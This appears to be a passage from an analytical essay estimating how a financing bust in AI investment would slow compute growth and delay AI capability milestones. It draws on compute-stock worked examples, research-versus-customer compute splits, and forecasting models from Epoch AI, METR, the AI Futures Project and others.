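Without a lag, spending in 2027 is 65% below the baseline, but the stock of compute is only 37% below it. The stock still grows by about a quarter a year in the bust, compared with nearly doubling on the baseline. For the stock to stop growing in 2027, spending would have to fall by about 80% from its 2026 level, to $146 billion. If spending stays low, the existing stock offsets less of the cut each year, because it becomes a smaller share of the baseline stock.

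The right-hand side of the table assumes chips come into use a year after companies pay for them, so deliveries in 2026 come from the $381 billion that the five companies spent in 2025. With this lag, the cut has no effect until 2028. If low spending continued, the shortfall would reach 55% at the end of 2029, almost the same as at the end of 2028 without the lag. Lead times therefore delay the loss but hardly reduce it, unless spending recovers quickly.

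The starting stock of 600 units is a guess, but changing it has little effect on the 2028 shortfall. With 600 units, the stock roughly doubles in 2026, whereas Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity recently grew 2.6 times in a year. Starting with 400 units fits that growth better and raises the shortfall only from 56% to 58%.

Other simplifications make the bust look worse than it might be. If owners kept their old chips longer and retired only 5% a year, the stock would end 2028 at about 2,250 units instead of 1,970. Until their buildings were full, companies with half-finished sites could also spend their smaller budgets entirely on chips. Since computing equipment makes up about 58% of a data centre's cost, the same money would buy about 1.7 times as much compute, and the 2027 stock would be around 1,920 units instead of 1,570. Nvidia might also cut its prices.

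The table counts every chip in the same unit, but newer chips are especially good at running AI agents. Epoch AI found that, for this reason, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year that raw compute grew 2.6 times. A bust would prevent the newest chips from being added, so it would reduce this capacity by more than the table suggests.

The table also covers the world's stock of compute rather than any one developer's. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. A developer with money could therefore keep growing quickly in a bust by outbidding other users. Even without a bust, though, there is less and less compute left to take from them. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than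 the total, they would have about 80% of it within five years.

A forum commenter thought a bust might reduce the compute behind the largest models of 2031 to as little as a third of the optimistic projection. That projection was 200–400 times the compute of the best models deployed at the time of the comment. The commenter reasoned that at least one company would survive with enough revenue, about $40–80 billion a year, to pay for several gigawatts of its own compute. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is already $67 billion, so that condition looks easier to meet now, provided customers keep paying after a bust.

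The worked example reaches a similar gap sooner. The baseline stock is 2.3 times the bust stock at the end of 2028, and the ratio would pass three in 2029 if baseline spending kept growing by 30% a year while bust spending stayed flat. The commenter's estimate therefore fits a bust that ends within a few years, or one that spares the richest developer, better than one that lasts until 2031.

### Research or paying customers?

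Developers also have to divide their compute between research and customers. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post written in response to *AI 2027*, argues that investors would push them to give more of it to customers. When the post appeared, investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, at $32 billion. If all three had a similar chance of building superintelligence, most of OpenAI's value must have come from its prospects as an ordinary consumer business. The post argues that in a bear market, shareholders would demand profits from products such as advertising and customer-service agents. They would be especially unwilling to fund a superhuman AI researcher, which earns nothing until it leads to something much bigger.

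One commenter doubted that OpenAI's investors could or would make it change course, and said that OpenAI was already doing what it could to raise revenue, so the main way to improve profits was to cut research. The second point on balance supports the post, because a company short of cash would then have little to cut except research. Another commenter pointed out that Google was at or near the front of the field while making large profits, so advanced research could continue inside a rich company even if independent developers had to give it up.

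At OpenAI, customers took a larger share of compute spending while spending on research compute kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1 billion on compute for other research and $1.8 billion on serving customers, so research and training took over two-thirds. By 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But OpenAI's spending on research compute was still on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, by Epoch AI's slightly higher count, because total spending was growing so fast. In a bust, without such fast growth, the same loss of share would leave much less compute for research.

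Anthropic kept more of its compute for research. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so research took 60% of the two combined. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on customers. It did this even though it didn't have enough capacity for its existing customers. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying users were running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic could have moved more research chips to those users, but it had plenty of investors' money and didn't need the extra revenue.

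Investors have also been more willing to pay for AI research than the forum post expected. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and investors then bought about $81 billion of its shares. This is good evidence of what investors will accept from a fast-growing company in a year when its shares are in demand, but weaker evidence of what shareholders would accept after losing most of their money.

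Developers also have a commercial reason to protect research. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A developer that stopped training new models could raise its profits for a few months, but would then start losing customers to rivals that hadn't stopped.

A developer under pressure could still cut research that doesn't contribute to its next product. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, show that most research compute goes on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models rather than on the final training runs of released models. If the developer kept the final run and dropped its more speculative experiments, customers would notice nothing at first, but algorithms would later improve more slowly. OpenAI has already changed its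 methods under commercial pressure. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI gave GPT-5 a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 partly because a larger one would have taken too long in a competitive market.

How much compute a developer would have to shift to serving customers depends on what caused the bust. If investors stop funding a developer while customers still want more than it can supply, it could earn more by shifting compute to them. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 with less than a third of its compute serving customers. To earn a quarter more at the same prices, it would have needed about a quarter more compute for customers, or at most an eighth of the compute it used for everything else. A profitable developer could therefore close a large gap in its finances without giving up much research.

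If the bust began because customers stopped buying, using more chips to serve them would earn nothing. The developer would have idle capacity that it had to pay for anyway, and it could use it for research until its money ran out or its contracts ended. Research might then get a larger share of the compute than before. A developer without large savings would soon have to give up the contracts and lose that capacity.

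An invented developer that always has 10% of the world's compute and gives 65% of its own to research illustrates the two effects together. In the worked example without a lag, it has 82 units of research compute at the end of 2026. Two years later it has 293 on the baseline but only 128 in the bust. If it also cuts research's share to 50% in the bust, research gets 98 units, still about a fifth more than before the bust. Research would have less compute than at the end of 2026 only if its share fell below 42%.

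In the bust, the developer has only 197 units of compute in total, so research would stay below the baseline even if it got all of them. To reach the baseline with research still at 65% of its compute, the developer would need 23% of the world's compute instead of 10%, and would have to take most of the difference from weaker rivals.

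## How much delay does slower compute growth cause?

In a financing bust, the compute stock would probably keep growing, but more slowly. How long this would delay a milestone depends on how closely AI capability follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) shows that if developers can improve algorithms only as fast as their compute for experiments allows, then halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

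### Why time horizons would slow in step with compute

The model consists of two equations. One links capability to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. F can be any smooth function that converts effective compute into a time horizon.

The other equation, which economists also use for research in general, describes how algorithms improve:

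dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and E is the compute developers use for experiments. A higher λ means extra experiments bring more progress, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

To get from these equations to the result, first divide the algorithm equation by A. The growth rate of algorithms is then proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it because the easy ideas have gone. The rate is steady only when the two effects balance, which happens when

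growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Next, the time horizon grows because training compute and algorithms both grow:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is roughly the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. Finally, suppose developers always split their research compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, so that C and E both grow at the rate g. Then

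growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

At OpenAI, research compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if γ was also constant. If γ stays constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The estimates of about 0.454 for γ and about 0.95 for λ/β imply that the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. Ten times the training compute would multiply the horizon by 2.8 if algorithms didn't change. If compute for experiments also rose tenfold and algorithms had time to respond, the horizon would grow by a factor of 7.7. More than half of the growth in capability comes directly from training compute, and the rest comes from algorithms that developers found by running experiments.

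The least certain assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. In this model, a developer would not improve its algorithms any faster by doubling its research staff or using AI to do the research. In another version of the model, human researchers count for 67% of the input to algorithms and experiments for 33%. If OpenAI's staff kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year while compute growth halved, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45% in that version, instead of 50%. The difference is small, despite the large weight on researchers, because their number grows far more slowly than compute.

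### A test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, a plot of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that the company trained in much the same way. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models directly on tasks from METR, though less carefully than METR usually does.

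This gave them 30 data points. They fitted one slope to all the data but allowed a different starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for starting levels (R² = 0.906), over a roughly ten-thousandfold range of training compute.

The largest models had somewhat shorter horizons than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest model had too little data for its size and wasted some of its compute. Replacing each model's actual compute with the minimum it would have needed at the best balance of size and data raised R² to 0.949.

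The paper doesn't treat the test as decisive, because the test covers only two families and the line may still bend at the top. The test also can't support the assumption about experiments. Algorithms barely differed within each family, so the data provide no evidence about what makes algorithms improve.

The time horizon may also be an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software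 Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure. Leading models had therefore passed the easy range by then, and some of the historical growth that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to compute may have come from how easy that range was.

### How a planned slowdown would move the dates

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 pace. On this path, OpenAI's compute keeps growing about as fast as before until around 2028, then grows more slowly.

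| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

The 2029 date comes from simply extending the trend. Going from o1's 39 minutes to a working month requires eight doublings, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days each.

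Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing fast, then makes the remaining progress at the slower pace. For example, going from one-week to one-month tasks takes about two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend of one doubling every seven months. The forecast adds about two years to that, which implies that the horizon grows at a little over a third of its old rate. This estimate is rough because the delays seem to be in whole years. Requiring 80% reliability also increases the delay, because AI reaches 80% on month-long tasks well after it reaches 50%, so more of the wait falls in the slow period.

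Diminishing returns make the delays longer still. The paper refits the Llama and Qwen data with a γ that can change with compute, and finds that γ shrinks as compute grows. This raises R² to 0.972, although a more flexible curve will always fit at least as well. With a shrinking γ, each doubling of compute adds less to the horizon, so developers need more doublings to reach one-week tasks, and more of those doublings come after growth slows. The paper concludes that its main forecasts understate the delay if returns diminish and overstate it if returns increase.

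These are forecasts of a planned slowdown, not a bust. In OpenAI's projection, spending never falls sharply, whereas a bust could begin in 2027 and cut spending within months. Part of the slowdown would happen even without a bust, because larger investments have longer lead times, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. If a forecast already allows for this, adding the full four years for a bust would count part of the delay twice.

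### Spending and time horizons since the study

Spending has not slowed since Whitfill and colleagues published their forecasts in November 2025. The five biggest spenders planned to roughly double their capital spending in 2026, and Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending had been quadrupling each year. This is consistent with the study's forecast of fast growth until 2028.

Time horizons, however, grew faster than before. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses Cotra's January 2026 forecast that time horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the old trend. The best model measured at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released only two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative.

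A rough check suggests that compute alone doesn't explain the jump. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If research compute was growing about fivefold a year (four times the spending and 30% more compute per dollar) and the horizon grew at the same rate, it should have reached about five hours six months later. The measured horizon was 12 hours, more than twice that. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the two models come from different companies, so the horizon could still be growing at nearly the same rate as compute.

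Later measurements can't settle the question, because METR warns that its tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. METR still had this difficulty in November, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's data on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, show an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predicted code from the company's own codebase. The models' error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

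*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment, offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using compute it already had. The commenter presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, capability can fall behind compute for two years and catch up within months. A developer with unused ideas and spare compute could then keep improving its models for a while after a bust stops its compute from growing.

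There is also evidence that AI is further from some milestones than METR's trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or almost three years at seven months each.

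The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the figures for how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date of a milestone by about eight months on the old trend. If the horizon grew only a third as fast, the same error would move the date by about two years.

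### How to calculate the delay from a bust

The delay from a bust depends on how far compute growth falls and whether it recovers. Let r be the new growth rate divided by the old one, both in doublings per year. If compute used to double every year and now doubles every two years, r is 0.5.

Suppose growth never recovers. A milestone that was w years away needs a fixed amount of effective compute, which now accumulates at r times the old rate. The remaining wait is therefore divided by r:

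new wait = w / r

Now suppose growth falls to r for L years and then returns to its old rate. In those L years, developers make only as much progress as they would otherwise have made in r × L years. They lose the rest and fall no further behind afterwards, so every later milestone slips by

delay = (1 − r) × L

The table compares the two cases for r = 0.35. If AI reaches a milestone before growth recovers, the delay is the same in both.

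| Wait without a bust | Delay if growth never recovers | Delay if growth recovers after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 years | 3.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 years | 9.3 years | 1.3 years |

Neither formula depends on γ or on the time horizon being a good measure. Both apply to any milestone that AI reaches at a certain level of effective compute, possibly including the Automated Coder, as long as algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. If Naam is right and AI is further from real-world milestones than it seems, w is larger. That makes the delay much longer if growth never recovers, but a temporary slowdown would still delay the milestone by the same (1 − r) × L years.

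After a temporary slowdown, compute might grow faster than its old rate and make up some of the loss. If it returned to its original path, and algorithms then had time to catch up, later milestones would not be delayed.

Compute growth can stay slow even after spending recovers. Suppose compute per dollar rises 30% a year and spending would also have risen 30% a year without a bust. The compute stock would then eventually have grown 69% a year. If spending instead fell, returned to its old peak and stayed there, the stock would eventually grow only 30% a year, because all the growth would come from better chips. That is half as many doublings per year, so r would settle at 0.5.

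### The delay from a two-year spending cut

In the worked example of the compute stock, companies spend half as much in 2027 and 2028 as they did in 2026. Without the cut, the stock grows from 1,265 to 4,510 units over the two years, or 1.83 doublings. With it, the stock reaches only 1,970 units, or 0.64 doublings. If research always gets the same share of the stock, r is 0.64 / 1.83, or about 0.35. Should growth then return to its old rate, the delay is

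(1 − 0.35) × 2 = 1.3 years

If new chips come into use a year after companies pay for them, the slow years are 2028 and 2029. The delay is then just under 1.4 years, and milestones due before 2028 don't move.

Returning to the old growth rate would require a strong recovery in spending. If baseline spending rose another 30% in 2029, the baseline stock would grow about 75% that year. To match that growth after the bust, companies would have to spend about $800 billion, more than twice as much as in 2028 but only slightly more than they planned for 2026. To catch up with the baseline by the end of 2029, they would have to spend about $2.8 trillion that year. If growth stayed at 35% of its old rate, a milestone that was three years away when the bust began would instead be 8.6 years away.

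The estimate of 1.3 years also depends on algorithmic progress slowing as much as compute growth does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about algorithms in the *International AI Safety Report*. They warn that companies may sharply reduce their investment in scaling if it doesn't generate revenue, and that training compute would then grow much more slowly than the recent fivefold or so a year. Capability gains would "depend more heavily on algorithmic progress". They cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* similarly expected developers to respond to limits on compute by investing more in algorithms, which would make up for part of the slowdown.

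Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves less room for this, because a developer with fewer chips for experiments also finds fewer improvements. The table shows the delay from the two-year cut, recalculated under different assumptions with the paper's estimates for λ/β and the weight of researchers.

| What happens to research during the bust | Delay |
|---|---|
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 1.3 years |
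| Algorithms keep improving at their old rate | 0.7 years |
| Researchers count as well as experiments, and staff keep growing 60% a year | 1.0 year |
| Researchers count as well as experiments, and developers stop hiring | 1.5 years |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to research compute, and developers also cut research's share of compute from 65% to 50% | 1.7 years |

Even if a bust didn't slow algorithmic progress, it would still cause about half the delay, because training runs would be smaller than planned. Hiring matters more in this example than in the paper's own check, because compute here less than doubles each year even without a bust, while OpenAI's research compute had been growing much faster. A developer that can't afford chips may not be able to afford new staff either, so a delay of 1.5 years is more plausible than 1.0 if the paper's estimate of how much researchers matter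 is right.

Bengio and colleagues could also be right about the first years of a bust even if Whitfill and colleagues are right about the long run. The formulas assume that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does, but in the algorithm equation it slows after a lag. Leaving out the lag made little difference while compute was growing so fast that the lag lasted only months, but it lasts longer when compute grows slowly. If λ is 1, a value chosen for illustration, AI would be only about 0.9 years behind at the end of 2028, because algorithms would still be improving faster than the smaller supply of compute could sustain. The gap would widen to about 1.2 years by the end of 2030 and then approach 1.3 years, so milestones would continue to slip slightly for several years after investors had returned.

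## Could AI-assisted research make up for the missing compute?

The estimate of a 1.3-year delay from a two-year spending cut assumes that developers can improve algorithms only as fast as their compute for experiments allows. If AI did more of the research, developers might make the same progress with fewer chips. This would probably shorten the delay somewhat, but the AI systems would need chips too, both to run and to test their ideas.

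The delay from a bust is measured against a world without one, where AI would also speed up research. A general speed-up therefore doesn't cancel the delay. AI makes up for the missing compute only if developers can use it in place of experiments, or if algorithms improve so fast that the missing chips are worth only a few months of progress.

### Would a crash matter at all?

In autumn 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble* that the AI boom was probably not a bubble like the dot-com one. He expected a crisis to have "at most modest effects" on when dangerous superintelligence arrives.

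AI shares can fall a long way without anything going wrong in AI research. If investors pay extra for a small chance that AI transforms the economy, prices drop whenever that chance looks a little smaller. Mowshowitz gave roughly a 25% chance that, within the next few years, the Nasdaq would fall by 20% and stay down for six months. He thought such a fall would usually not mean that AI progress had slowed, though it would presumably slow it slightly.

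His other reason is that compute was scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic were short of chips, and rents were rising even for older chips. He saw no way for chipmakers to produce enough new chips to make the old ones worthless within three years.

A commenter asked how this could be right when short timelines depend on AI companies raising huge sums for data centres and for skilled people who produce training data by hand. The commenter added that after a crash, investors might refuse even sensible projects for fear of looking irresponsible. Another commenter replied that the American or Chinese government could pay instead.

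Mowshowitz and the first commenter are partly talking about different events. A 20% fall lasting six months is a fairly mild equity correction, and the market had one in 2022. Capital spending by the five largest spenders stayed at about $150 billion in 2023, then rose by about half in 2024. If the 2022 fall slowed the build-out at all, the slowdown lasted about a year. The commenter's objection is much stronger for a financing bust, which is more severe.

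Neither of them discussed whether AI could replace some of what the money buys. A reader who wrote to Todd thought a bust would slow algorithmic progress partly because fewer people would join the field. AI could plausibly do some of the work those people would have done, but it is less clear that it could replace the missing chips.

### How the AI Futures Model combines labour and chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model behind its forecasts. In simplified form, it has four steps:

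experiments completed = a mix of coding labour and experiment compute

research effort = experiments completed × research taste

growth of software efficiency = research effort, reduced as new ideas get harder to find

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

People and AI both supply coding labour. As effective compute rises, AI also gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. More capable AI therefore speeds up research by writing code faster and choosing better experiments.

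Coding labour is a poor substitute for compute in this model. Ten times the experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times the coding labour raises it only two- or threefold. Even unlimited coding labour would raise it no more than about 15-fold, because programmers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. By the model's figures, a bust that halved a developer's experiment compute would reduce its research effort by about 24%, and the developer would need three to six times as much coding labour to make up for that.

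Better research taste has no such ceiling in the range that matters, because a researcher who picks better experiments gets more from each chip. But with Lifland's median settings, taste alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating. If AI had taken over all the research and got no more chips or coding labour, each doubling of its research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations the doublings would get faster instead, and in those cases a bust might hardly matter once AI had taken over the research.

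A member of the AI Futures Project ran the model with no growth in training or experiment compute from a chosen date, using Kokotajlo's settings from around the end of 2025.

| When compute stops growing | Automated Coder | Delay | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | early 2030 | none | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 1 year | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | about 9 years | over 5 years |

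With the 2027 freeze, progress runs at about a quarter of its normal speed. Growth in training compute normally provides roughly half of the progress, and the freeze ends that growth. Software provides the other half, and over the following 12 years it improves at an average of about half its normal speed. Software progress slows gradually because researchers keep the chips they have and lose only those they would have received later.

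The 2029 freeze causes a much shorter delay because the developer has had two more years of growth and is only 1.2 years from the milestone. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved to November 2027. If he is right, a complete freeze at the start of 2027 would come less than a year before the milestone and probably delay it by a year at most. If Lifland's August median of January 2030 is right, the same freeze would come three years before the milestone, as in the last row, and could delay it by most of a decade.

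A financing bust would be milder than a freeze. In the worked example of a two-year spending cut, the compute stock still grows by about a quarter a year, and growth later recovers. The table is therefore better evidence about timing than about how long the delay would probably last.

In August the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate the leading developer's training runs explicitly. A better algorithm improves an AI only after a developer uses it in a training run, so a shortage of training compute also delays the benefits of finished research. The change somewhat slowed the simulated progress after the Automated Coder, and lets the group estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute.

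### A simpler model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and some of them have enormous effects. One, which controls how quickly AI's time horizon accelerates, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026 by Thomas Kwa, reduces the model to eight parameters. Its main equation is

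growth rate of S ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so when AI can do three-quarters of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining quarter and get through four times as much research. The share f rises with effective compute, C × S, along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

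With compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, the model's median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032. The date is most sensitive to β and to how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Changing the weight on labour relative to compute has very little effect on the date, because both grow fast in this model.

A bust breaks that condition, so the relative weights matter. With α and ζ in the middle of METR's range, a developer that lost half its compute would need about ten times as much effective labour to keep its research going at the same speed. If AI was doing half the tasks before, it would have to do about 95% of them. Across METR's full range for the weight on labour, the developer would need four to 160 times as much labour.

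METR took compute growth as given and didn't report a run with slower growth, but its equations can be solved for one. With every parameter in the middle of its range, AI reaches 99% automation around the start of 2033. If compute grows at 35% of its normal rate in 2027 and 2028, as in the two-year spending cut, and then returns to METR's growth rates, AI reaches 99% automation in late 2034, about 1.8 years later.

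This delay is longer than the earlier estimate of 1.3 years, even though AI does a growing share of the research. In METR's model, compute growth slows to about a doubling a year after 2029, so lost growth takes longer to replace. AI's help doesn't make up for the lost compute because it also arrives later: a developer with less compute has less capable AI, which can take over fewer research tasks. AI makes research much faster in this model with or without a bust, but the delay still lasts about as long as compute takes to regrow.

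### Do experiments limit research?

The models differ on whether plentiful AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In METR's simple model, enough labour can always replace missing experiments, even if the amount needed is absurd. The 15-fold ceiling in the AI Futures Model prevents this. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, research depends only on experiments, so it slows in proportion to compute.

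Other forecasters ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement without more compute, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson and his co-author Houlden model this mainly from past trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. If such an explosion is possible, a bust that came after AI had taken over research might delay superintelligence very little.

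One argument that AI-assisted research could make up for the missing compute is that researchers can change what they work on. Lifland expects developers with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs more thought and fewer chips. If so, estimates of the need for experiments based on past research may be too high, because human researchers had growing supplies of compute and little reason to economise on it.

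A counterargument is that research taste itself comes from experiments. One forum commenter describes taste as rules of thumb that researchers learn by seeing what works. Those rules become less reliable as the field moves on, so researchers have to run new experiments to replace them. On this view, even brilliant AI researchers' judgement would get worse over time if their developer had too few chips.

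Evidence about past algorithms also suggests that compute matters more than it seems to. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the individual innovations it tested gave small compute savings that were the same at every scale. Together these came to less than a tenfold gain, and less than 10% of the total improvement extrapolated to 2025. Most of the decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations that save more compute in larger models.

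For example, suppose a new design is no better than the old one for small models but needs only a third as much compute for models ten times larger. A developer whose training runs stopped growing at the smaller size would gain nothing from it. A bust could therefore slow algorithmic progress even if researchers, human or AI, kept finding ideas at the same rate.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious, and says that such innovations could support an argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. They are also weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future. The implication for a financing bust seems clearer, because a bust would postpone the larger training runs that these innovations need.

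The speed of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. In the two-year spending cut, the developer ends up with 2.3 times less compute than planned. To make up for smaller training runs, it would need an extra nine months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, or about four months at tenfold.

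Developers could test this directly now by giving similar research teams the same AI tools but different amounts of compute, then comparing how much each team improved training. If a team with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, and those improvements still worked in large models, a bust would do much less harm than Whitfill and colleagues' main model implies. METR's note recommends repeated trials of how much AI speeds up researchers, which would help estimate how much labour AI adds.

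### Why the timing of a bust matters

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides a model simple enough to solve by hand. The paper is about a pause agreement between rival countries, in which research stops while the compute stock keeps growing. The same equations apply to a financing bust, in which research would continue while the stock grew more slowly.

Gan measures capability on a scale, F, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress along it follows

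speed of progress = θ × 10^F × √(research compute)

where θ is a constant. The 10^F term is AI's help with research, which makes research ten times as fast by the end as at the beginning for the same compute. The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the speed. Compute doubles every six months, so with a constant research share its contribution to speed doubles every year.

If compute never grew, the whole step would take 31.7 months. With growth, the developer gets through the same amount of work in T months, where

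17.3 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 31.7

which gives T = 18. The 17.3 is 12 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. The table applies the same method to a complete freeze and to a milder bust, in which compute keeps growing at 35% of its old rate.

| When the bust starts to affect compute | Total time if compute stops growing | Total time if growth falls to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 months | 18 months |
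| At the Automated Coder | 31.7 months | 24.5 months |
| 6 months later | 23.3 months | 20.8 months |
| 12 months later | 19.2 months | 18.7 months |

A freeze on the first day causes a delay of almost 14 months, while the same freeze a year later causes a delay of about one month, because by then the developer has four times its original compute and has finished more than half of the work. The date of a bust can therefore matter more than its size. A full freeze after a year causes less delay than a much milder slowdown that begins at once.

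If chips already on order keep arriving for nine months to a year, even a complete halt to new orders on the day the Automated Coder arrives would delay superhuman science by only one to three months, similar to the delays at the bottom of the table.

AI's help with research accounts for much of this resilience. Without that help (the 10^F term), the step would take about 30 months with growing compute and 81 months with frozen compute, a delay of about 51 months. With it, the same freeze causes a delay of 14 months, so AI makes up for nearly three-quarters of the lost time in this case.

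The developer could also give research more of its compute. The 18-month path gives 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. If the developer stopped serving customers and gave capability research 95%, the step with frozen compute would take 23 months instead of 31.7. But few developers could afford to give up their customers during a financing bust.

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from data. The result depends heavily on that number. In Gan's slower case, the step takes 36 months at full speed, and a freeze after one year would add 28 months instead of one, with the same growth in compute. The tenfold increase in research speed is also an assumption. The equation has no separate term for ideas getting harder to find, which is the main reason AI does more to offset a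 compute shortage here than in METR's model.

### Where did the speed-up of 2026 come from?

If AI had recently sped up research without extra chips, that would be a reason to expect shorter delays. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To reach METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

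METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. In late 2025, other factors probably mattered more.

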